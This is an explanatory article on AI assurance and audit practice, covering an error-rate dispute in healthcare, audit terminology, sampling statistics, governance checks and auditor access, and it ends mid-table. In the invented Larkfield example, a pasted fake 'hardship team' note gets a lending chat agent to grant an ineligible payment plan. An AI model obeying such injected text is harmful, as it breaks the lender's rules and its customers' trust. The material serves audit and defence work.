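# AI assurance and audit as a profession: the shortage of trained auditors and the case for external review

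## What AI assurance is and who carries it out

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system and its management are trustworthy. It ranges from tests a developer runs on its own product to a formal audit by an outside firm. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a young market whose customers want reason to believe that the AI they build or buy works as intended. The people who do this work come from accounting, software testing, certification and AI research, and they do not yet form a single profession.

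A dispute in Texas illustrates what AI assurance is for. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' care, draft progress notes and track what is delaying a discharge. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same number. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that the model generates. In September 2024 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company over the figures, which he called "likely inaccurate". Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied any wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and paid no penalty. The company did agree to disclose how it defines and calculates any such measure that it uses in marketing.

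Pieces had checked its product with a system that picked clinical summaries at random. A second AI model compared them with the medical records and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviewed and corrected the flagged ones. This procedure is sensible but has an obvious weakness, because errors that the second model misses are not counted if physicians read only the summaries it flags.

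If the rate is per summary, a hospital testing the claim itself would need to check about 300,000 summaries, even if none contained a severe error, to support "below one in 100,000" with 95% confidence. It would also need to know what counts as severe, and Pieces itself pointed out that the industry has no common standard for classifying such errors. The attorney general's office did not answer Healthcare Dive's question about how it had investigated, so outsiders have little means of settling the dispute over the figure.

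### Evaluation, verification and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between several words for checking that people use interchangeably. Its distinctions fit the hospital case well enough to adopt here with small changes of wording.

| Term | Meaning | Applied to the advertised error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measuring or analysing the properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it | Counting the errors in a sample of summaries |
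| Verification | Confirming whether a specific claim is true | Recalculating the rate from the maker's records |
| Assessment | Any activity that evaluates, verifies or does both | Counting errors, recalculating the rate, or both |
| Audit | A systematic assessment by a qualified party, against stated criteria and on recorded evidence, that ends in a conclusion others can rely on | Examining the sampling, the definition of "severe", the physicians' reviews and the resulting rate against criteria fixed beforehand, then reporting whether the claim holds |

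The phrase "stated criteria" is important because someone has to set the requirements before an audit begins, or the auditor cannot know what evidence to collect. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, defines an audit as obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils specified requirements. Without an agreed definition of a severe error, an auditor at Pieces would have had to invent one.

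ISO/IEC also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification concerns results that already exist, such as a tool's error rate at other hospitals last year. Validation concerns whether a claim is plausible for a particular future use, such as using the same tool on a new hospital's cancer ward, with that hospital's record system and patients. A buyer needs both, but a maker's brochure usually covers past results. The umbrella term for all of these activities is conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements, whether the maker or an outside body does it.

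A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with known answers. A benchmark score is an evaluation result, which is much less than an audit. Suppose a hospital uses a note-writing tool whose model answers 95% of the questions on a medical exam correctly. The hospital knows how the model did on those questions under the tester's chosen settings, but not whether the installed tool pulls up the right patient's record or whether tired staff catch its mistakes. It also has no requirement that defines whether 95% is a pass. An auditor might well use the score as one piece of evidence among others.

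### The maker, the user and the outside party

ISO/IEC calls a check first-party when the provider of the product does it, second-party when someone with an interest in using the product does it, and third-party when the checker is independent of the provider and has no such interest. If Pieces hired a consultant who worked under its direction, the consultant's review would still be first-party, because Pieces would control it.

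Regulators are hard to place in this scheme, because ISO/IEC counts those who enforce consumer protection among the representatives of users. By that definition, the Texas attorney general checked Pieces as a representative of the hospitals. Writers on AI mostly use "third party" more broadly, to mean any organisation that neither built nor uses the system, including government testers.

The ISO/IEC vocabulary also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A firm that no AI company controls may still lack impartiality if it hopes for a particular answer.

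Hospitals do a fair amount of checking as users, though unevenly. Using a 2023 survey, the University of Minnesota School of Public Health reported that about 65% of US hospitals used AI-assisted predictive models, and that 61% evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Better-funded hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to run both checks than hospitals that relied on outside developers. This is worrying because hospitals that buy from vendors have the greatest need to test vendors' claims. The survey covered prediction, such as which patients will deteriorate, so it is only a rough guide to what hospitals do with note-writing tools.

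Within a company, risk managers divide the work into lines of defence. The operating teams form the first line. In a hospital, these are the clinicians and IT staff who run the tool and correct its errors day to day. Risk and compliance staff form the second line. They set limits, such as the error rate at which the hospital switches the tool off, and check whether the operating teams keep to them. Internal audit, the third line, examines the work of both groups and reports to the board, so its findings do not have to pass through the managers whose work it has examined.

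Internal audit is separate from those teams but belongs to the same company, and its role depends on what it audits. A hospital's internal auditors are users checking a supplier when they test the vendor's tool, but the hospital is checking itself when they test its own controls over AI.

Companies have not settled who belongs in which line for AI. BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, leads a government-convened group on building an AI assurance profession. It notes that no single regulatory requirement determines who inside an organisation is responsible. Many organisations spread the job across risk, technology, legal, compliance and audit teams.

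### Certificates, accreditation and degrees of assurance

An outside party can issue its finding as a certificate. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) repeats the ISO/IEC definition of certification as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons", meaning a formal statement by an outsider that one of these meets a standard.

An accreditation body assesses whether an organisation is competent and impartial enough to certify, test or inspect others. In Britain that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. BSI, the British standards body, uses "accredited certification" only where an accreditation body has formally recognised the organisation that issues the certificate. A hospital that receives a certificate from a vendor therefore has to look up both which standard it covers and whether its issuer is accredited. Accreditation is meant to be recognised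 across borders, and since January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has managed the international recognition arrangements, according to UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

It is also worth checking what a certificate covers. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI in healthcare, with standards for governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. The programme does not validate or certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. This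 gives its patients some assurance about how the network oversees its AI tools, but not about the error rate of any one tool.

Accountants also distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance, and AI writers have begun to borrow the distinction. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, short of certainty. The accountant gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that the company has stated its error rate correctly in all material respects. Limited assurance rests on less work, largely questioning staff and checking whether the numbers are consistent. The accountant then gives a negative conclusion, that nothing came to their attention to suggest the stated rate is wrong.

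The two sentences sound alike to a lay reader but rest on very different amounts of evidence. American standards call roughly the same pair an "examination" and a "review", and *AT Section 101*, from the US regulator of company auditors (PCAOB), refers brokers and dealers to a separate standard for each. An error rate that has passed only a review deserves less weight in a purchasing decision than one that has passed an examination.

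### Everyday business systems and frontier developers

One market for assurance covers everyday business systems, such as the hospital's note-writing tool and software that ranks job applicants or scores loans. Accounting firms have moved into this market from financial audit. PwC Canada has launched a service called Assurance for AI, Deloitte's British and Australian firms offer algorithm assurance, and EY and KPMG sell work on AI governance, risk and compliance with new rules. *The trust problem with AI* places these services on a range from consulting to independent assessment, so a client has to ask which it is getting. The article, which British Columbia's accountants' body (CPABC) republished from its national counterpart, CPA Canada, makes the profession's own case for entering the field, though it concedes that accountants will need AI engineers and lawyers on their teams.

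Certification and testing bodies compete for the same clients. BSI sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets, and it measures bias using an international standard, ISO/IEC 24027. The market also includes consultancies, insurers and specialist algorithm auditors. The UK government estimated that more than 524 companies operate in the British market, of which independent third-party firms are a fairly small part.

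Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, which Brundage and colleagues define as models no more than a year behind the state of the art. Laws tend to use thresholds of computing power and revenue instead. An auditor of such a company would examine the whole organisation rather than any one product, including how well it guards its models against theft, what it does with systems it uses only internally, and who decides that a model is safe to release. The auditor would also consider risks such as deliberate misuse (for example, cyberattacks), systems that pursue the wrong goal, and social effects like addiction to AI.

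The providers are fewer and newer. Specialist non-profits such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce assess frontier systems. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. By the definitions above, much of this work is evaluation, with some verification, and not a full audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for grading frontier audits and place the best current practice at the lowest level. Some of the authors have an interest in the proposal, since they include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the product-testing company UL Solutions, and the lead author works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits.

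The two markets overlap when a business product runs on a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of the downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. This seems too strong for error rates, since an auditor can count mistakes in the summaries without knowing how the model was trained. The argument is more persuasive for anything the downstream company does not control. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) give the example of Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm that lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form. Testing Belo's own software would not have revealed this risk.

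### What researchers call an audit

The Belo story comes from a review, published in August 2026, of how researchers audit AI systems rather than models alone. Davis and colleagues searched six academic databases in November 2024 for documents that mentioned AI or algorithms within three words of "audit" or "auditor", and added 77 from their own collection, making 4,259 in total. After discarding duplicates and retracted papers, three reviewers screened the rest and kept 58. To qualify, a document had to propose, conduct, support or review an audit of AI, and the audit had to examine how a system's parts fit together, or how the system fits with its surroundings or other AI systems. The reviewers deliberately didn't define "audit", so the collection gives a fair picture of how the word is used in this literature.

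The 58 documents in the review use the term "audit" loosely. Only 26 of them (44.8%) contain the term "auditor", and more than half don't specify an auditor role. Most describe joint work among several parties without making clear who leads or who is responsible for the result. Developers of the system take part in nearly half of the audits, and almost three-quarters of the documents take an internal approach, largely because insiders have the access. In such arrangements, the review notes, "the auditor effectively becomes the auditee". Fewer than 5% of the documents refer to an established standard or certification. 38 of the 58 (65.5%) only propose or conceptualise a way of auditing, while the rest apply an existing method.

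Davis and colleagues compared the 58 documents with system audits in aviation, which use independent outside auditors, follow a recognised standard and test evidence at the level of the whole system. The documents all met the last condition, because it was required for selection, but mostly failed the other two. They concluded that the documents resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

That verdict applies only to the kind of literature the search covered. The search favoured academic work, stopped in late 2024 and left out the texts of international standards, so it misses much of what accounting firms and certification bodies do for paying clients. It also covers only audits that look beyond the model, so the percentages may not hold for AI auditing in general. Within those limits, there is a clear gap between what audits claim to examine and what they do examine. About a third of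 the documents were from healthcare. In one of them, the researchers claimed to audit AI systems that classify melanoma but measured only the model, with figures such as sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches. Those figures would tell a clinic thinking of buying such a system very little about how it would perform when the clinic's own staff used it.

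## How an AI audit is carried out, step by step

Published procedures for AI audits follow much the same order, though no single one is binding on auditors. The auditor agrees the scope and criteria with the company, collects evidence, tests the system, examines how the company manages it, drafts findings, hears the company's corrections, reports, and later checks what the company has fixed. Brundage and colleagues propose a workflow of this kind for frontier developers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, uses a similar one to audit organisations that build or use AI.

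Both procedures rely on the company's cooperation. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes a seven-stage scheme by Ojewale and colleagues that also allows for outsiders who cannot query the system directly. The first stage is discovering that an AI system is in use, and the last is advocacy, in which the auditors take their results to an audience that can press for change.

Larkfield Loans, an invented consumer lender, will serve as the example of a cooperative audit. Its AI agent answers customers' questions in online chats and runs on a language model that Larkfield buys from a developer. The agent looks up accounts, tells borrowers what they owe and when, and can set up a payment plan for those who qualify. Larkfield has told its funding bank that the agent misstates a borrower's figures in fewer than 1% of chats, and the bank wants an outside auditor to check that claim.

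### Agreeing scope and criteria

The auditor starts with the company's claim, a description of the system and any known risks. The ICO's auditors ask colleagues about complaints against an organisation before they first meet it. They use a draft engagement letter as the agenda for that meeting and choose from 13 areas, such as statistical accuracy, human review, and discrimination and bias. The step ends with a formal letter that sets what the auditor will examine and by when.

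Larkfield and its auditor agree on three criteria:

- The agent misstates a figure in fewer than 1% of chats, at 95% confidence. A misstatement is any balance, payment or due date that differs from the ledger at the time. Only chats in which the agent quotes a figure count, since small talk would dilute the rate.
- The agent never gives a payment plan to a borrower who does not qualify.
- Larkfield's risk manager approves every change to the agent's instructions, as the company's own policy requires.

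The audit covers the agent as borrowers use it, including the account lookup. It excludes phone calls, chats in languages other than English, and the developer's training of the model. It also does not test whether the agent treats groups of borrowers equally, which some laws require auditors to measure with specified ratios.

This step usually goes wrong because the scope is too narrow or the criteria are too vague. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets a company technically meet its commitments while the serious risks go unexamined, and they want auditors to be free to widen the scope as problems emerge. They also concede that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet for frontier systems.

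Ordinary business systems are not much easier. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a 2025 pilot, run from Singapore, that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants found that deciding what to test took considerable work, even though they had all volunteered. The scheme has run as a standing programme since July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

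Exclusions are legitimate, but readers easily overlook them. When the ICO audited AI recruitment tools, it excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data (Inside Global Tech, *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools*, 2024). An employer who knew only that the regulator had audited "AI in recruitment" might assume the audit covered a chatbot that interviews candidates.

### Requesting evidence

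Next, the auditor sends the company a list of documents and records to provide. The company should return enough for the auditor to trace each claim to its source. The ICO asks for policies, technical specifications, risk registers, product designs and similar documents, and reads them before the audit days begin. Larkfield's auditor asks for the chat logs, the ledger, every version of the agent's instructions, the complaints file and the company's own test results. The auditor and the company negotiate separately how far the auditor may look inside the model.

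Missing records are a common obstacle. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points to incomplete documentation and poor logging, and notes that developers working on several projects at once tend to treat record-keeping as optional. Companies also withhold material. The UK government found that they worry about commercial confidentiality and, when they are unsure what an auditor needs, may fear that sharing too much will put their systems' security at risk.

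Larkfield cooperates, but before April its logs did not record which version of the instructions the agent was using, so the auditor cannot tell whether the older chats came from the present system. The auditor limits the test to May, when a single version ran all month, and writes down the reason.

### Testing the system

A test requires a working system, a set of cases and a way of judging the answers. It produces a count of failures, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors fix the questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, so that nobody can adjust the standard afterwards. They also want the auditor to confirm that the system under test is the one customers use.

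The testers in the Singapore pilot mostly built test cases for the particular application. They rarely used ready-made benchmark questions, except to check for offensive or unsafe content in public-facing applications. Human reviewers and other language models marked the answers, and many testers warned that model judges need human checks. The foundation also recommends testing intermediate steps, since a tester who looks only at the final output may not learn where an error arose. At Larkfield, a wrong balance could come from the model or from an account lookup that returned the wrong borrower's record.

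Larkfield's auditor draws 300 chats at random from May's records, one per borrower. Two reviewers compare every figure the agent quoted with the ledger as it stood at the time and find no errors.

### What 300 clean chats show

Zero errors in a sample does not mean a zero error rate. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

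p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For samples of more than about 30, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of three" when a side effect does not appear in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

| Trials, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
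| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

Larkfield's 300 chats are therefore just enough to support "below 1%". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) puts the exact minimum at 299 clean trials for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. If checking a chat takes ten minutes, Larkfield needs about 50 hours of reviewing to support the 1% claim and about 500 to support the 0.1% claim. The same arithmetic gives the 300,000 summaries that a hospital would need to check the error rate advertised by Pieces.

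A single error in the 300 chats would have raised the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the auditor would then have needed 473 chats with no more than one error to support "below 1%". The auditor can also choose a confidence level other than 95%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with a different kind of AI system, uses the general form 1 − δ^(1/N), where N is the number of runs, all without a failure, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. At 90% confidence, about 45 such runs are enough to support a failure rate below 5%.

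The formula depends on the trials being independent, and in test sets they often aren't. Testers tend to write a few templates and produce many variations of each, and a system that handles one variation will probably handle the others from the same template. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per template and ρ measures how alike their results are. Suppose Larkfield's auditor had written 30 questions with ten variations each, and ρ was 0.1. The divisor would be 1.9, the 300 trials would count as about 158 independent ones, and the bound would rise to roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a fuller statistical model where the clustering is serious.

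The marking must also be accurate. If a model judge catches only 80% of wrong figures, a clean result limits the errors the judge can detect to 0.99%. The limit on all errors is then 0.99% divided by 0.8, or about 1.24%, and Larkfield's claim would fail on the same 300 chats. An auditor can estimate the judge's catch rate by planting known errors, and a company that relies on a model judge ought to be able to supply that rate.

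### Unusual conditions and determined attackers

Even a perfect count covers only conditions like those in the sample. Larkfield's 300 chats came from ordinary borrowers in May, so they are no guide to a month when interest rates change and thousands of people ask about their new payments at once. Kaur argues formally that, without an assumption connecting the test cases to real use, a clean test places no upper limit on the real failure rate, because the failures may occur in situations the test barely covered.

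Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary traffic, so the prompts may still be close to what real attackers write.

Unlike ordinary users, attackers search for an approach that works and then reuse it. An agent that fails in one chat in a million under ordinary use can fail every time for someone who has found the right wording.

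Larkfield's auditor therefore has a specialist spend two days trying to get the agent to break its rules. The specialist pastes in a fake note from Larkfield's "hardship team", and the agent grants a payment plan to a test account that does not qualify. The trick works in all five attempts, so the agent fails the second criterion outright, despite the 300 clean chats.

A failed attack would have been harder to interpret. Kaur counts a hundred messages from one expert, each building on the last, as a single trial. How strongly a failed trial suggests that a system is sound depends on how often the same expert breaks a system known to be weak, compared with a sound one. In Kaur's hypothetical examples, if those rates are 90% and 10%, one failure multiplies the odds that the system is sound by nine. If they are 90% and 85%, it multiplies them by only 1.5. Kaur notes that laboratories almost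 never report the rate for weak systems, although they often have suitable ones to measure it on.

### Examining governance

A test describes the system at one time. To judge whether the company would notice and correct a later fault, the auditor examines its controls, the rules and routines meant to keep the system in order. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) distinguishes two questions an auditor has to answer about each control: whether its design is adequate and whether it operates in practice.

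Auditors draw on an organisation's policies, the records those policies should have produced and the staff who work under them. The ICO interviews key people, watches processes over shared screens and sometimes visits in person. The audit should produce a judgement on each control, with the evidence behind it. The most common mistake is to read a sensible policy without checking the records or talking to staff.

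Larkfield's approval rule is well designed. To see whether staff follow it, the auditor picks 20 changes at random from the past year's log and asks to see the risk manager's approval for each. Larkfield cannot find four of the approvals.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what it certifies

Some audits examine only how an organisation manages its AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, which consist of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI. A certification auditor checks that the organisation's system meets the standard's requirements and that staff follow it. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates.

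The certificate shows that a company manages its AI in an orderly way, but not that a given system is safe, because the standard sets no maximum error rate for a lender's chat agent or any other product. Larkfield could in principle earn the certificate while its agent misquoted one balance in 20, provided it had assessed that risk, made someone responsible for it and acted on its own monitoring. The company could also pass the 300-chat test without an adequate management system, if a talented engineer happened to be looking after the agent.

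A technical audit has the opposite limits. The Singapore pilot was a technical audit because its ground rules required, in the AI Verify Foundation's words, "technical testing (not process compliance)". Larkfield's bank has reason to want both kinds of audit. It can learn from the technical audit how the agent behaves now, and get some idea from the management audit of whether Larkfield would catch the agent misbehaving next year.

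### A prototype that combines the two

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to build a procedure that covers both management and results. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, use "audit" more narrowly than is usual here, for checks on what a finished system produces, and call the combination "assurance". They set five requirements for it. It should:

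- examine both the process of building a system and the outcomes
- cover every stage of the system's life and everyone involved, including the people it affects
- give the assessor clear instructions
- lead to concrete recommendations
- come with evidence that it is usable and effective.

The prototype has four parts. A chart shows who is responsible for what at each stage, from the first business case to monitoring after launch. An interview script has questions for each role. A grading table describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for process and outcome. A report template has four possible overall grades, the lowest of which means the assessor did not get enough access to judge. That grade is useful because it gives the assessor an alternative to passing or failing a company that withholds evidence.

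Two members of the research team tried the prototype on real systems at two organisations, each with more than 1,000 staff. At a private firm they interviewed four employees about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already shut down. At a public agency they interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They also showed the prototype to six experienced practitioners from finance, the car industry and a non-profit, whom they found through their own contacts and referrals.

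The interviews revealed several problems. The document tool existed largely because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted its intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an employee who would use the tool wanted to know how it affected people seeking homes but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had left gaps in institutional knowledge at both organisations. The researchers concluded that assessment is most valuable early, before a company has spent money on the wrong thing.

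The practitioners mostly found the prototype thorough and easy to learn, but they disagreed about how often assessors would make mistakes with it and how serious the mistakes would be. One thought it was less suited to general-purpose AI. Another could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third party.

The evidence for the interviews is encouraging, but there is little evidence for the rest of the method. The team did not collect data, performance records or documentation from either system, so it did not properly test the half of the method that examines outcomes. It also interviewed none of the people affected by the housing tool. The assessors had designed the prototype themselves, and PwC, which sells AI assurance, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work. Kim and colleagues call their results exploratory and ask for long-term studies that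 compare teams using the method with teams that don't.

### Drafting findings and hearing corrections

At Larkfield, the auditor turns its notes into draft findings. A good finding sets out the criterion, what the auditor saw, why it matters and what the company should do. The ICO typically sends its draft within 10 to 15 working days of the audit. In it, the ICO rates each area in scope, describes each breach of the rules and its risk, and ranks its recommendations by priority. Weak drafts tend to list what the auditor did without reaching a conclusion, or include so many trivial faults that a serious one is easy to miss.

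The company then gets a chance to correct factual errors. Larkfield finds one of the four missing approvals in an old email. The auditor checks the date, accepts the approval and changes the finding to three unapproved changes out of 20. That is enough to show that the control fails, but with such a small sample, the true share of unapproved changes could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

Larkfield also asks the auditor to delete the finding about the fake note, arguing that no real borrower would try such a thing. Larkfield is disputing the finding's importance rather than correcting a fact, so the auditor keeps the finding and prints the objection beside it. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording company responses in this way, with arbitration for disputes the two sides can't resolve.

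At this stage, correction can turn into negotiation that softens the report's wording with each draft. The ICO limits surprises by raising its concerns at the end of each audit day, while staff can still produce more evidence, and it keeps the final say over the report's content.

### What the report must state

The final report should let a reader who wasn't involved in the audit work out what the auditor's conclusion covers and how far to trust it. Brundage and colleagues list most of what the report needs to include, and it should also state the audit criteria.

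| Part | What Larkfield's auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | The chat agent as borrowers used it in May, running version 12 of its instructions, and Larkfield's control over changes to them |
| Exclusions | Phone calls, other languages, equal treatment of groups and the model's training, which the parties left out by agreement; chats before April, because the logs lacked version numbers |
| Criteria | Misstated figures in fewer than 1% of chats; no payment plans for borrowers who do not qualify; approval of every change |
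| Confidence | 95% for the error rate in ordinary chats; no numerical estimate for attacks |
| Conclusions | Larkfield meets the first criterion and fails the other two |
| Reasons | No errors in 300 random chats; the same trick worked five times out of five; three of 20 sampled changes lacked approval |

The recommendations follow from the reasons. Brundage and colleagues also want the auditor to explain why it excluded anything, so that readers can tell whether it set a sensible limit or was refused access.

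Published results often omit basic figures. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result with exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials. In that result, from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an early model, four of 328 prompts led to harmful responses. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can calculate that the rate per prompt is between about 0.3% and 3.1%, but they cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to a user.

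Even a careful report can mislead if the company quotes only its most favorable finding. Larkfield would like to advertise "independently audited: errors below 1%" and leave out the payment plans. Brundage and colleagues suggest the board should receive the full report, while the public gets a summary with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. The ICO publishes its own executive summary, which includes the areas that need improvement, and keeps the detailed findings private. It also warns that an inspection of three to five days "cannot be deemed to be conclusive".

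### Following up, and when findings expire

An audit may change nothing if it ends with the report. Under the ICO's procedure, the organisation has to accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation and write an action plan that sets out how and when the work will be done and who will do it. The ICO's audits of recruitment tools produced almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them, according to the ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report*. That is promising, but accepting a recommendation doesn't show that a company has carried it out. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* calls for evidence that a company has closed each finding, and auditors who rely on the company's word have not done this check.

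Larkfield makes the risk manager's approval a technical requirement, so staff can't release a change without it. It also rewrites the agent's instructions so that the agent ignores any note pasted into a chat. A month later the auditor tries the fake note again, with several new variations, and the agent refuses them all.

However, the repair also made the finding Larkfield was proudest of out of date. The 300 clean chats came from version 12 of the instructions, and the agent now runs on version 13. The new wording may have made the agent more cautious or disrupted how it reads out balances, and someone has to draw a new sample to find out.

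Findings can also go out of date even if no one at the company changes the system. The developer may update the underlying model, or Larkfield may start lending to a new group of customers who ask different questions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every conclusion to come with the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or be reviewed again when one of them materially changes. They would match the frequency of checks to the pace of change. Slow-moving matters such as governance would get a thorough review once or twice a year, a new release or serious incident would prompt its own review, and automated monitoring of the system's behaviour would run continuously.

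Deciding which changes count is difficult. Accountants have working thresholds for when an error is large enough to matter, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. Larkfield's auditor settles for a simple rule that the conclusion on errors lapses when the developer changes the model, when Larkfield changes any instruction about figures or payment plans, or after 12 months, whichever comes first. A new greeting doesn't make it lapse. Larkfield can follow this rule only if the developer tells it when the model has changed, so it is worth requiring that notice in the purchase contract.

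## What auditors are allowed to see, and how much confidence follows

Larkfield's auditor could do its job with chat logs, a ledger and some approval records. An auditor of the company that built the underlying model needs to see far more, and its conclusions depend largely on what the developer agrees to show. Writers on AI auditing call access to a model black-box if it covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box if it includes some of the internals, and white-box if it includes all of them. Access to company records and staff is separate, since a developer can give full access to its model and still keep its committee minutes private.

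### What each depth of access can establish

Suppose Wexcombe, a fictional frontier developer, claims that its newest model cannot usefully help someone make a biological weapon, and that the company confirmed this before release. Each kind of access lets an auditor test a different part of the claim.

| Access | What Wexcombe provides | What the auditor can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
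| Outputs only | The model, through the same kind of connection that customers' software uses | Whether the system refuses a set of dangerous requests | Whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter is hiding it |
| Partial internals and logs | A version without safeguards, and samples of the training and testing logs | Whether Wexcombe ran its tests as described and whether the results recur | Whether Wexcombe has trained a more dangerous model that the samples omit |
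| Full internals | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the right to retrain it | Whether a little extra training brings back an ability that Wexcombe says it removed | Whether managers waited for the test results before the release |
| Records and interviews | Release decisions, incident reports, meeting notes and time with staff | Whether the responsible committee saw the results and approved the release | Whether the model behaves as the committee's papers describe |

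A filter can fail, so refusals alone are weak evidence that a model is harmless. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test a version without guardrails, known as a "helpful-only" model, to estimate the worst a system could do. Access to a model's full internals is also useful, but researchers can interpret only part of what the weights do, so auditors with this access still rely heavily on experiments.

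Records and interviews work best together. Wexcombe's minutes might show that the committee approved the release on the right day, but a committee member might tell the auditor that they had ten minutes to read the test report.

The usual labels for access are imprecise. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades, the lowest of which involves "black-box" access. But their version includes several variants of the model, its written reasoning, the scores it gives to possible next words, and a switch for the safety filters, little of which an ordinary customer would get. Readers of an audit report therefore need to check the list of what the auditor received.

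Auditors also need time and computing power. METR's inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used $400,000 in model credits that OpenAI paid for, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of an entire audit at their lowest grade.

### Abstraction errors

An auditor can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a company as enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways it can happen.

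**An audit may cover only a developer's best-behaved model.** A frontier developer has many models, including research versions, previews for partners, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Wexcombe's public chatbot might pass every test while auditors never examine an internal coding agent that can change the company's own servers.

After an audit, a system can behave differently if the company adds a tool, relaxes a filter or sends some users' requests to another model, even if the original model's weights stay the same. Larkfield's move from version 12 to version 13 of its instructions was a small example. The same problem occurs when an auditor tests a trial set-up that never matched what customers use.

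Testing a model on its own can lead auditors to misjudge the risk of the system it runs in. A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack in a single chat but help with one when an agent program breaks the job into many harmless-looking steps. Conversely, a model with a tendency to deceive users may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls.

Wexcombe might protect its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but store its model weights where too many employees can copy them. A thief could then run the model without those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, citing cases at OpenAI and Google.

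Brundage and colleagues conclude that the best unit to audit is the whole company. Their conclusion is convincing for questions such as whether Wexcombe can protect its model weights from theft. But a buyer like Larkfield often has a narrower question, which a narrow audit can answer as long as nobody presents the result as a verdict on the developer.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, grade how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe a company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Each level includes the access provided by the levels below it. Brundage and colleagues consider the costs very uncertain.

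| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | Main methods | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
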